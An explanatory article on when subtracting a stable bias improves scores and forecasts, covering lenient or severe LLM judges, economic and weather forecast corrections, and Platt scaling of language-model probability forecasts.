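# Correcting systematic leniency and severity in language-model graders and numerical forecasts

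## What a stable bias is and when removing it helps

A bias, or systematic error, is the part of an error that recurs in the same direction. A kitchen scale that shows 30 grams with nothing on it has a bias, and so does an economist whose inflation forecasts come out half a point too high year after year. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and notes that a correction can compensate for it once its size is known. The usual correction is to find the average gap between past readings and the truth and subtract it from the next reading. This works when the next gap resembles the past ones, but otherwise it can leave the reading further from the truth.

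The problem now also arises with language-model judges, or graders, which are language models that score or label outputs, usually those of another model. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that researchers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Suppose a judge scores a few hundred answers out of 10 and averages 7.4, while people who read the same answers average 6.2. The people's scores are the reference labels, the trusted judgments used to check the judge, so this judge is lenient by 1.2 points. Leniency is a stable tendency to score outputs better than the reference does, and severity is a stable tendency to score them worse. If a judge looks for harmful content, leniency means missing harm.

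In one setting of *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a Mistral-based judge of search results was clearly lenient. It rated 21.5% of passages as more relevant than human assessors did and only 7.5% as less relevant, whereas random errors would have been about equally common in both directions.

### Bias and random error

The judge's score for an answer is j = q + b + e, where q is the reference score, b is the bias and e is a random error that averages to zero. Averaging r independent repeats of the same score divides the variance of e by r but leaves b unchanged. If the judge's repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a bias of 1.2 points, the average of 16 repeats has a standard deviation of 0.2 but is still, on average, 1.2 points too high.

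Consistency is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and had two language models score each answer three times under the same rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave three identical scores on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Yet their average scores were 23.0 and 9.5 points above the human average, and scoring each answer more times would have barely changed those gaps.

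Those models are small and old, but some newer models show the same pattern. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, agreed almost perfectly with their own verdicts on a second run but favoured whichever answer was in a particular position. Across pairs shown in both orders, the favoured position won about 62% and 69% of the time respectively, compared with 50% for a judge with no position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of 50%.

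Collecting more answers does not help either, because extra comparisons narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate without correcting it (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*). In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) split the variance of a model's benchmark score into parts that come from the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, residual noise and the choice of judge. Adding questions shrinks every part except the last, which shrinks only when judges are added. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance when a single judge scored a single answer to each question. The choice of judge also mattered in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, where scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between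 ten runs of one judge.

### Offset, slope and case-dependent bias

The simplest bias is an offset, which adds the same amount to every score. Suppose people give a second model's answers an average of 5.6 and the judge, again 1.2 points lenient, gives them 6.8. The judge and the people both put the two models 0.6 points apart, because the offset b cancels in the subtraction: (q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂. A constant offset therefore doesn't need correcting if the goal is only to find out which model is better and by how much.

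A stable bias matters when a decision depends on the score itself. If a model must average 7 before release, the lenient judge passes a model that people would score 6.2. The bias cancels out in a comparison only if the same judge scores both models. If a lenient judge scored last year's model and a severe one scores this year's, the difference between the models' scores includes the difference between the judges.

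A bias with a slope grows or shrinks as quality rises. For example, a judge that follows j = 3.06 + 0.7q still gives 7.4 at q = 6.2, as before, but it adds 1.86 points to an answer worth 4 and only 0.36 to an answer worth 9. If people rate two models 5 and 7, the judge rates them 6.56 and 7.96, which shrinks the gap from 2 points to 1.4. Subtracting 1.2 from both scores leaves the gap at 1.4.

Real judges compress the scale in this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge scored essays 0.59 rubric levels below the human label in the lowest band and 1.09 levels below it in the highest. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the error changes sign between weak and strong essays. Noise in the human labels can cause part of this pattern. If an essay reached the top band partly because its human rater was generous, almost any other rater's score will look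 too low.

A judge can also spread its scores more widely than a human does. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater scored 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from finished software, and a version that a language model had cleaned up. The judge and the human ranked the versions similarly, but the gap between the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large, mostly because it scored the raw code so low. With only one human rater, it is hard to tell whose scores were off, but adding a constant to the judge's scores could not reconcile the two because it would leave the gap unchanged.

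Finally, a bias can depend on the answer's length, its position, or the model that wrote it. In the MT-Bench scores of Zhu and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave GPT-5.2's answers 7.91 and the Claude judge gave them 8.49. For the Qwen model's answers, the Qwen judge gave 8.02 and the Claude judge gave 5.99. Whichever judge is more accurate, the Qwen judge is stricter on GPT-5.2's answers and much more generous on Qwen's. This kind of bias does not cancel out when one compares models, and it can reverse their order. Pass-or-fail judges inherently have a variant of this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same error rates can inflate a low pass rate and deflate a high one. Corrections for these judges therefore start from sensitivity, the share of correct answers the judge labels correctly, and specificity, the share of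 incorrect answers it labels correctly.

### What a calibration set supplies

An average score of 7.4 could come from an unbiased judge grading answers worth 7.4 on average, or from a lenient judge grading answers worth 6.2. Raising every q and lowering b by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so the bias cannot be determined from the judge's scores alone. Adding more judges does not solve this problem, because any leniency they all share becomes part of the panel's average.

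Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that head-to-head comparisons alone cannot determine the size of a large class of biases. In their model, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on the difference in quality plus c times the difference in some feature x, such as elaborateness. Adding δx to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. Fitting such a model still produces an estimate of the bias c, but that estimate comes from the assumptions used in the fit.

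Some biases can be detected without reference labels. Swapping the order of two answers exposes position bias, and scoring terse and elaborate versions of the same content exposes a bias toward elaboration, because the versions are equal in quality by construction. Measuring a judge's overall leniency or severity requires a calibration set, which is a set of cases that have both a judge score and a reference label. The mean of judge score minus reference label over the set estimates an offset. Fitting a straight line to the pairs also estimates a slope. Separate estimates for each model or topic can detect a bias that depends on the case, but they require more labels.

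The number of labels needed depends on the aim. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, constructed an artificial judge that scored answers 0.71 points lower than GPT-4 on average, on a five-point scale, and used a narrower range of scores. A straight line fitted to 100 labelled answers cut the error in the average to 0.04 on 200 fresh answers and the typical error on a single answer from 0.74 to 0.36. Using 1,500 labels with the same kind of line did no better. The correlation between the judge's scores and GPT-4's stayed at 0.896 throughout, because shifting and rescaling scores cannot reorder them. Tiwari's LLaMA judge had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human scores, so taking 23 points off each of its scores would correct the average but leave the judge about as poor as before at telling good answers from bad.

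Morandi also states that any such correction assumes that the calibration cases are of the same kind as later cases, and that neither the judge nor the human raters drift, or change how they grade, in the meantime. A judge can drift even if the model stays the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the example verdicts in a judge's prompt, on two sets of questions about videos. When the examples were evenly balanced or skewed toward rejection, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. When they were skewed toward acceptance, it rose to 29.5 points above the consensus on one set and 19.5 on the other. Someone who rewrites the examples after collecting the calibration set may well subtract the wrong amount.

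### When subtracting the bias lowers the error

One inequality accounts for both too few labels and a changing bias. Let b₀ be the bias during calibration and b = b₀ + d the bias at the time of use. The analyst estimates b₀ by the mean of k past errors, each with variance s². If those errors are independent, the estimate has mean b₀ and variance s²/k.

Without a correction, the next score has an expected squared error of b² + s², by the standard split of squared error into squared bias plus variance. Subtracting the estimate removes b₀ and leaves d, but it also brings in the estimate's own scatter, so the expected squared error becomes d² + s²/k + s². The last term is the same either way. Correction therefore lowers the expected squared error only if

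d² + s²/k < b².

Suppose a judge on a 100-point scale has a past bias of 10, errors with a standard deviation of 20, and 25 calibration cases. Then s²/k = 400/25 = 16. If the bias stays at 10, correction cuts the squared-bias term from 100 to 16. If the bias has shrunk to 4, then d = 4 − 10 = −6, and correction raises the term from 4² = 16 to 36 + 16 = 52. The table gives the same calculation for other values and the result of subtracting only half the estimated bias.

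| Bias at the time of use | No correction | Full correction | Half correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 16 | 29 |
| 8 | 64 | 20 | 13 |
| 6 | 36 | 32 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 52 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 116 | 29 |

Substituting d = b − b₀ turns the condition, for a positive past bias, into b > b₀/2 + s²/(2kb₀). Here the right-hand side is 5 + 0.8, so full correction helps only while the bias stays above 5.8. More calibration cases can reduce only the 0.8, so even if the past bias is measured perfectly, more than half of it must remain for full correction to help. Beyond a modest number of labels, the stability of the bias therefore matters more than the precision of its estimate.

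If the bias has not changed, the rule requires only that it be larger than its standard error, which is 4 in the example. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025), in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, reach a similar conclusion for clinical laboratories, where recalibration does not help if the error is smaller than the uncertainty of the correction. They add that only the constant part of a bias is worth correcting, since a part that varies over time soon returns. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) gives a statistical example in which, with small samples, a correction adds more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias.

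Removing the bias reduces error proportionally more for an average of many scores than for a single score. For a single score, the random term of 400 remains, so in the good case the expected squared error falls only from 500 to 416. For an average over hundreds of scores, that term nearly vanishes, and the error falls from about 100 to about 16. The correction is less accurate when past errors are correlated, as they often are, because consecutive forecasts miss the same recession or many answers respond to the same question. A correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of the 25 errors raises the variance of their mean from 16 to about 54.

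Forecasters can hedge against a change in the bias by subtracting only half the estimate. This gives up some of the gain when the bias holds, but in the example it reduces error for any bias above 2.9. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) found that a coefficient of around 0.5 was a robust starting point for correcting the average of US professional forecasts, although the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts a year ahead. Forecasters can also use a dead zone, which blocks any correction too small to stand out from the noise. In *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a dead zone blocked more than 96% of corrections on stable data, and the gains came from forecasting models whose bias persisted. A bias that is obvious in old data may still be of little use for correcting new forecasts, as *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real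 Time* (Croushore, 2026) found for inflation.

Nobody knows b or d in advance, so the inequality can't be applied mechanically, but it does suggest what to ask about any proposed correction. How was the bias estimated, and from how many cases? What evidence, from later dates or from other models' outputs, shows that the bias is stable? If it isn't stable, how much worse does the correction make the scores or forecasts?

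## Economic and weather forecasts: subtracting the average past error

Forecasters get reference labels without extra work, because the outcome of every forecast eventually becomes known. Economists and meteorologists therefore have long records they can use to test whether subtracting the average past error improves the next forecast.

### Three ways to estimate the correction

The simplest correction, described earlier, subtracts the average of the last several errors from the next forecast. A longer window averages out more noise but includes errors from conditions that may have ended. Nobody can score a five-day forecast until five days have passed, so its correction can't include errors from forecasts issued in the last five days.

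Weather services often use a decaying average, which gives recent errors more weight and needs no fixed window. Glahn (2012), in *Bias Correction of MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, gives the update formula that the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) adopted in 2006:

d(t+1) = (1 − α) d(t) + α (F − O)(t)

Here d is the correction to subtract, F is the uncorrected forecast, O is the observation and α is the weight on the latest error. If the current correction is 2 degrees, α is 0.05 and the latest uncorrected forecast was 5 degrees too high, the new correction is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.15 degrees. The computer needs to store only one number for each station and lead time, because d includes every earlier error, each with a weight that is multiplied by 1 − α each day.

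The choice of α trades speed against noise. The table shows how fast the correction responds at three values of α, and how much variance it adds to a forecast with independent daily errors and a constant bias.

| α | Days for an error's weight to halve | Share of a sudden new bias removed after 30 days | Added error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 | 45% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 79% | 2.6% |
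| 0.10 | 7 | 96% | 5.3% |

NCEP used a weight of 0.02 for its global forecasts and 0.05 for a short-range system, according to a 2010 forecaster training module from UCAR, a consortium of US universities for atmospheric research. Zhu and Cui (2013) note in *Optimum Usage of Prior Forecast Information for Bias Correction* that the right weight depends on the lead time, variable, season and region. NOAA still uses the method in its *National Blend of Models*, which combines many forecasts into a common starting point for US forecasters.

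Economists have fewer data points, and the economy can change abruptly. A forecaster who waits for a five-year average to reflect a change in the level of inflation will be wrong for most of those five years. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied a faster method, intercept correction. In its most common form, according to *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, the forecaster treats the model's latest error as evidence that the mean has moved and removes the whole error from every later forecast.

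Suppose a structural break, a lasting change in how the economy behaves, leaves a model's forecasts too high by b, and each forecast also has an independent random error with variance s². Subtracting the latest error from the next forecast removes b but doubles the variance to 2s², because the latest error also has a random part. By the earlier rule for when correction lowers error, with a single calibration case, this helps only if b is larger than s. With s = 1, the correction cuts the expected squared error from 10 to 2 after a break of 3 points, but doubles it from 1 to 2 if there was no break. Subtracting only half of the latest error gives 3.5 after the break and 1.25 if there was none.

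If each error tends to resemble the one before, subtracting part of the last error from the next forecast can help even without a break. For errors that average zero and have a correlation of ρ with their predecessors, subtracting a fraction c of the last error multiplies the variance by 1 + c² − 2cρ. The best fraction is c = ρ, and subtracting the whole error helps only if ρ exceeds 0.5. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* gives an example using monthly forecasts of airline traffic in 1953, whose errors had a correlation of about 0.54. Subtracting half of each month's error from the next forecast cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103, while subtracting all of it would have cut it only to 128. Twelve months are too few to prove much, but the result is close to what the formula predicts.

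### Why removing bias can increase the typical error

A forecast that is 5 degrees too warm one day and 5 degrees too cold the next has no bias, even though it is wrong by 5 degrees on both days. Bias is the average error, so errors of opposite sign cancel, while mean absolute error is the average size of the errors regardless of direction. A correction can reduce bias and still increase mean absolute error.

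Glahn found this in forecasts from Model Output Statistics (MOS), which uses regression equations to turn a weather model's output into forecasts for particular places. The test covered 1,319 US stations from January 2011 to May 2012, lead times of up to 11 days, and α values of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. In the cool season, when the raw forecasts were too cold overall, every value reduced the bias, and 0.1 reduced it most. In the central United States, the raw temperature forecasts for 11 days ahead were about 3°F too cold on average, and correcting them with α = 0.05 reduced the bias to 0.06°F. However, α values of 0.075 and 0.1 increased the mean absolute error in the cool season, while 0.025 and 0.05 consistently reduced it in both seasons.

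The larger values of α did worse because they respond too strongly to single errors. After one forecast that is much too warm, the correction lowers the following forecasts, even though most of that error was chance. These needless adjustments raise forecasts as often as they lower them, so they barely affect the seasonal bias, but each one can make a day's forecast worse. The ranking reversed when Glahn averaged forecasts and observations over 20-day periods before comparing them. Every value of α then improved on the raw forecasts, and the larger ones did best. The right α therefore depends on whether the user needs single forecasts or average temperatures over several weeks.

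A more flexible correction can make forecasts worse. *A Comparison of Two Methods of Bias Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint* (Glahn, 2013) compared a decaying average with α = 0.04 to a straight line fitted to the last 30 days of forecasts and observations, a method then common in local forecast offices. Both kept the overall bias within 0.2°F. The decaying average also cut the mean absolute error by about 0.25 to 0.30°F at short lead times and about 0.20°F at long ones. The straight line did about as well for the first days, but for temperature forecasts more than a week ahead it was worse than no correction.

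Fitting the line requires estimating a slope as well as an offset from only 30 pairs, and forecasts that far ahead are weakly related to what happens. The fitted slope can even be negative, so that a warmer forecast produces a colder corrected one. Glahn reduced this problem by using the slope only when the correlation over the past month exceeded 0.44, and otherwise subtracting the 30-day average error.

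According to UCAR's *Bias Correction in Ensembles*, bias makes up only 10–20% of total error under most weather conditions, so even a perfect correction can help only a little. If that share refers to squared error, removing all the bias would reduce the typical error by 5–11%.

### When the weather regime changes

The UCAR module teaches forecasters to ask whether the current weather regime, a pattern that persists for weeks or longer, will continue. If it will, the bias will probably continue too, and the corrected forecast is usually better than the raw one. The module's clearest example of a successful correction is from the mountains around Boise, Idaho, in September 2006. Raw two-day forecasts of maximum temperature had mean absolute errors of 10°F or more in some rugged places, and a correction based on the previous 30 days reduced the errors to between 1 and 4°F. Such biases often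 have a fixed physical cause. For example, a coarse weather model can place a valley station at the wrong altitude, and that mistake is the same every day.

Other causes of bias disappear. In one of the module's exercises, snow has covered the ground for unusually long and the forecasts have been too warm throughout, so the correction lowers them. When a warm spell melts the snow, the raw forecasts no longer have the same bias, but the correction keeps lowering them until enough new errors have entered the average. Suppose the forecasts were 4 degrees too warm while the snow lasted and are unbiased afterwards. A month after the thaw, the correction still lowers them by 2.2 degrees with α = 0.02. With α = 0.1 it lowers them by less than 0.2 degrees, but the larger α adds the noise that Glahn measured.

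The module includes similar warnings for an area that moves from under a stationary ridge of high pressure to near a trough, and for floods after a long drought. The correction can also fail on a single event without any change of regime. If the model usually forecasts temperatures that are too low, the correction raises them. When a cold front then arrives earlier than the model predicted, the raw forecast is already too warm, and the correction makes it warmer.

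These teaching examples include no statistics on how much a regime change reduces accuracy, but Glahn's first study contains a real case. At Appleton, Minnesota, temperature forecasts for two days ahead ran too high in March 2011, and the correction with α = 0.1 grew until it was lowering them by 5°F. The test then skipped the warm season and resumed on 1 October with the corrections left over from 31 March, just as the forecasts began to run too low. The α = 0.1 correction changed direction and eventually raised the forecasts by as much as 2.5°F, but by then the run of low forecasts had ended. The correction with α = 0.025 never rose above zero, so it never raised the low forecasts and much of the time lowered them further.

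The gap between seasons in the record made this case worse. MOS used separate equations for the warm and cool halves of the year, so the bias could change on 1 October even if the weather did not. Glahn proposed running both sets of equations for two months around each switch and gradually shifting the weight from one to the other. The switch is easier to handle than a thaw because forecasters know its date in advance.

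### Testing for bias that comes and goes

The standard test of forecast bias, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz published in 1969, is a regression of outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + random error

An unbiased forecast should have an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. The analyst tests both conditions jointly because either estimate alone can mislead. With an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 2% is right on average, but a forecast of 6% corresponds to an average outcome of 4%. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is not 0, the forecasts are off by a constant amount, which subtraction can remove. The joint test can be inaccurate in small samples, so Croushore uses a simpler version and checks only whether the mean error is zero.

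Passing either test over a whole sample does not show that forecasts were unbiased throughout. If inflation forecasts were one point too high for ten years and then one point too low for ten years, their mean error would be zero. But an economist who estimated the bias after the first decade and subtracted it from later forecasts would have made them two points too low. Failing a test does not show that the bias is stable, either. If the forecasts were two points too high in the first decade and unbiased in the second, the mean error over the whole sample would be one point, and subtracting it would make the now unbiased forecasts one point too low.

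Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan (2016) developed a test for this situation. The analyst tests for bias in a window of, say, five years, then moves the window forward one quarter at a time to the end of the sample. If the test statistic exceeds a critical value in any window, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased throughout. Testing so many windows at the usual critical value would often show bias by chance, so the test uses a higher one. In Croushore's inflation data, it is 11.75 for five-year windows and 9.96 for ten-year windows, compared with 3.84 for a single test of the mean error. The mean error in a five-year window must therefore be about 3.4 standard errors from zero, rather than the usual 2.

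The two approaches give different results for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US private-sector forecasters that began in 1968. Croushore studied its average forecast of inflation over the coming year. For forecasts made from 1971 to 2022, inflation exceeded the forecast by an average of only 0.025 percentage points, which is far from statistically significant, but the rolling windows showed bias in many periods. If the sample ends in 2018, inflation was below the forecast by an average of 0.105 points, which is also not significant. These averages imply that forecasts made from 2019 to 2022 were about 1.6 points too low on average, a large bias that is not apparent in the whole-sample average.

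### Could anyone have used the bias in survey forecasts?

A rejection in a past window shows that a correction would have helped then, if someone had already known the bias. Croushore asked whether an economist could have estimated the bias at the time and used it to improve the next forecast.

For each quarter, Croushore used only the data an economist would have had at the time, averaged the survey's errors over the previous five or ten years, and subtracted that average from the new forecast. He also tried subtracting only half the average, and correcting only when the Rossi–Sekhposyan test had found bias. The inflation results cover forecasts made from late 1980 to 2018, because Croushore excluded the pandemic as a shock that forecasters could not have foreseen. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, applied the same procedure to Croushore's data on current-quarter corporate profits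 as a share of GDP, through 2023.

Statistical agencies also revise their economic figures for years after publication. The table gives results for an economist who measured past errors against the newest figures available at each date. Each number is the root-mean-square error of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the original survey, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The profits columns show results for the same kind of corrected forecast, scored first against the early official figures and then against the latest revised ones.

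| Correction | Inflation, 5-year window | Inflation, 10-year window | Profits, early figures, 5-year | Profits, early figures, 10-year | Profits, latest figures, 5-year | Profits, latest figures, 10-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, every quarter | 1.122 | 1.215 | 1.390 | 1.333 | 1.018 | 0.934 |
| Full, only when the test finds bias | 1.080 | 0.990 | 1.342 | 1.292 | 1.004 | 0.981 |
| Half, every quarter | 0.991 | 1.066 | 1.111 | 1.093 | 0.997 | 0.954 |
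| Half, only when the test finds bias | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.097 | 1.089 | 0.992 | 0.981 |

For inflation, removing the full average error every quarter made the forecasts 12% worse with five-year windows and 22% worse with ten-year windows. Half corrections and the test both helped, but the best result in the table was only a 2% improvement. When Croushore measured past errors against each quarter's first published figure instead, the most cautious version improved the ten-year result by 6%. None of the inflation differences was statistically significant, so correction may have made no real difference.

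Correcting the profits forecasts made them 39% worse with five-year windows and 33% worse with ten-year windows, measured against the early figures. Even the half corrections made them significantly worse. Croushore attributes this to dramatic changes in the bias over time. The choice of reference figures probably contributed too. The statistical agency has tended to revise the profits share upward, often long after the first release. Over the whole sample, the early figures exceeded the forecasts by a statistically insignificant 0.05 percentage points on average, but the latest figures exceeded them by 1.2 points. An economist who measures errors against revised figures will therefore raise the forecasts toward the revised level, making them too high if the target is the early figure.

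Two other results fit this explanation, since a correction moves forecasts toward whichever reference the analyst used to estimate it. When Croushore used the early figures both to estimate the bias and to score the forecasts, the full correction made the forecasts only 5% and 3% worse. When he scored them against the latest figures, the ten-year correction made them nearly 7% better, a statistically significant gain.

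Croushore reports that Eva and Winkler (2023) also found no gain when they tried to use past bias to improve forecasts of many more economic variables. Faust, Rogers and Wright, however, found bias in the first official GDP releases of the G7 countries and could use it to predict later revisions. One reason for the difference may be that professional forecasters learn from their mistakes. They miss a change in the economy for a while, then recognise it and adjust their methods, so the bias may be gone by the time it is clear in the record.

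### Correcting only when the bias exceeds the noise

*Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* uses a dead zone to decide when to correct, which is simpler than Croushore's test. The method improves prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome a set share of the time, here 90%. The standard procedure it builds on keeps the interval centred on the forecast and widens it when too many outcomes fall outside. If the forecast is persistently too low, the interval must widen enough to reach the outcomes above it, and the half of the added width that lies below the forecast is wasted.

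The new method estimates the bias using a decaying average with a weight of 0.05 on the latest error. It shifts the centre of the interval by this estimate only if the estimate is larger than half the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of recent errors from their median. For independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, this threshold is about 0.34s, while the estimated bias of an unbiased forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.16s. An unbiased forecast's estimate would cross the threshold by chance about 3.5% of the time.

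The experiments used artificial series whose average level jumped by 5 halfway through. One forecasting model, a ridge regression (a form of linear regression), was fitted once to the first 500 points and never updated, so its forecasts were about 4 points too low after the jump. To cover 90% of outcomes, the standard procedure needed intervals 8.67 wide, the new method needed 5.50, and an analyst who knew the exact bias would have needed 3.43. When the series also became more variable at the jump, the method improved the ridge model's Winkler score by 32%. This score is the interval's width plus a penalty for missed outcomes, so lower is better. The other model, a random walk, forecasts that the next value will equal the last one, so it adjusted to the new level almost at once. The method barely changed this model's score (0.5% worse) because there was no lasting bias to remove.

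The method has not yet shown a gain on real data. On records of electricity use, transformer temperature and weather with no known shift, the scores were 6%, 8% and 15% worse. The paper calls these results neutral because they were not statistically significant, but it used a one-sided test for improvement, which could not have detected harm. The calculated false-alarm rate of 3.5% also assumes independent errors, while consecutive errors in forecasts many steps ahead tend to be similar. On the weather data, the bias estimate varied about eight times as much for forecasts 12 steps ahead as for forecasts one step ahead.

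A threshold prevents corrections based on noise, but it doesn't help when a real bias ends. In Croushore's inflation results with ten-year windows, the test turned a 22% loss into a 1% gain. In the profits results with five-year windows, it reduced the loss only from 39% to 34%, because the past errors were large enough to pass the test but predicted the next error poorly. The ridge model could have the same problem if someone retrained it on data from after the jump. Its 4-point bias would vanish at once, but ten steps later the decaying average would still add about 2.4 points to the forecast, well above the threshold of roughly 0.35.

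## Probability forecasts made by language models

A language model that forecasts a yes-or-no event, such as whether a clinical trial will finish, usually states a probability. Subtracting the average past error, as forecasters do with temperature and inflation, works poorly for probabilities. Taking 0.1 off a forecast of 0.05 gives an impossible −0.05. The same change in probability can also have very different effects on the odds. Moving from 0.50 to 0.55 barely changes them, while moving from 0.94 to 0.99 raises them from about 16:1 to 99:1. And the average error can be zero even when the forecasts are biased. If events forecast at 0.7 happen 80% of the time and an equal number forecast at 0.3 happen 20% of the time, the errors cancel, so subtracting their average corrects neither bias.

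### How Platt scaling works

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, avoids these problems by working with log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log odds are 0 at p = 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. The method applies a slope a and an intercept b, then converts the result back to a probability:

corrected log odds = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

corrected probability = 1/(1 + e^(−corrected log odds))

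The slope corrects forecasts that are too close to 0.5 or too far from it. A slope above 1 moves them away from 0.5, and a slope between 0 and 1 moves them toward it. The intercept corrects a general bias toward "yes" or "no" by moving every forecast in the same direction.

A forecast of 0.7 has log odds of 0.85. Multiplying them by a slope of 1.73 gives 1.47, or a probability of 0.81. If the forecaster also leans toward "yes" and needs an intercept of −0.5, the log odds fall to 0.97 and the corrected forecast is 0.72. The same slope and intercept turn a forecast of 0.3 into 0.12. The analyst finds the slope and intercept by minimising the log loss on past forecasts with known outcomes. Log loss is a penalty that grows steeply as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

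The Brier score and calibration error show whether the correction worked. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often events given similar probabilities happened.

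### The AIA Forecaster's comparison

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared several corrections in *AIA Forecaster*, using 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has OpenAI's o3 model research each question ten times and then combines the answers. They found that language models hedge toward 0.5, probably because of how developers train them on human feedback, and that changing the prompt did little to stop it. For example, o3 estimated the weekly chance that someone would break a swimming record at about 0.13%, which implies roughly 0.6% over the month, but its forecast for the month was 3%.

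The table gives Brier scores for three ways of setting the correction. The first uses a slope of √3, about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. For each question, the second fits the correction to all the other questions in the benchmark. The third fits it to a different benchmark.

| Correction | Slope fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
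| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Least squares | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can follow almost any pattern of bias, while least squares fits a straight line. When fitted on another benchmark, Platt scaling lost about half its gain and isotonic regression lost nearly all of it. A flexible correction can also learn the quirks of the questions used to fit it. More data reduces this disadvantage. On 4,974 questions, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found almost identical Brier scores for isotonic regression (0.0756) and Platt scaling (0.0757), compared with an uncorrected score of 0.1140.

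Platt scaling may have helped slightly less than the table suggests. The full system also scored 0.1076, but its supervisor agent had already reduced the score to 0.1125 by researching disagreements among the ten forecasts.

Extremizing averages the log odds of several forecasts and multiplies the average by a constant. This is equivalent to Platt scaling with no intercept, applied to the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.75, which Platt scaling with a slope of √3 raises to 0.87. Averaging the log odds instead gives 0.79, which the same slope raises to 0.91. Alur and colleagues chose Platt scaling because it works on a single number and can therefore be applied after the supervisor's revision.

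Both methods make a forecast worse when it is on the wrong side of 0.5. Raising 0.7 to 0.81 cuts the squared error by 0.055 if the event happens but adds 0.170 if it doesn't. On average, the change helps only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the old forecast and the new one. The same halfway rule applies to subtracting a known offset.

A slope of √3 is not safe for every forecaster, because it makes overconfidence worse. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested were overconfident, the opposite of hedging. They prompted those models directly, without the AIA Forecaster's searching and averaging.

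### Opposite biases in different sources

A single correction can have the right slope and intercept on average and still leave forecasts biased within each source of questions. Suppose a system forecasts 0.5 for every question from two sources of equal size, and the events happen 60% of the time in the first source and 40% in the second. The best overall intercept is zero, so the correction changes nothing. Adding 0.41 to the log-odds of forecasts for the first source and subtracting 0.41 for the second would remove both biases.

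Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, uses such offsets for the nine sources in ForecastBench. All the sources share a slope and an intercept, and each adds its own offset:

corrected log odds = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b + δₛ

Here δₛ is the offset for source s. Murphy reports that the forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket, a prediction market, but underconfident on DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistical series. The DBnomics bias may not come from a language model, because in Murphy's main system a simple statistical method answers those questions. An offset also moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it corrects overconfidence only if most of them lie on the same side of 0.5. Otherwise the source needs its own slope.

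The first version of Murphy's paper shows that a global correction can make some forecasts worse while repairing errors in others. It scored forecasts on an index equal to 100 minus the average absolute error in percentage points. For a simple version of the system, without search or tools, global Platt scaling changed the index from 74.7 to 74.5, while source offsets raised it to 78.2. Some sources, such as questions about new vaccines, had base rates near zero, so their forecasts were rightly extreme, and the global correction pulled them toward the middle. For the full system, the index rose from 81.0 to 83.1 with the global correction and to 83.5 with offsets.

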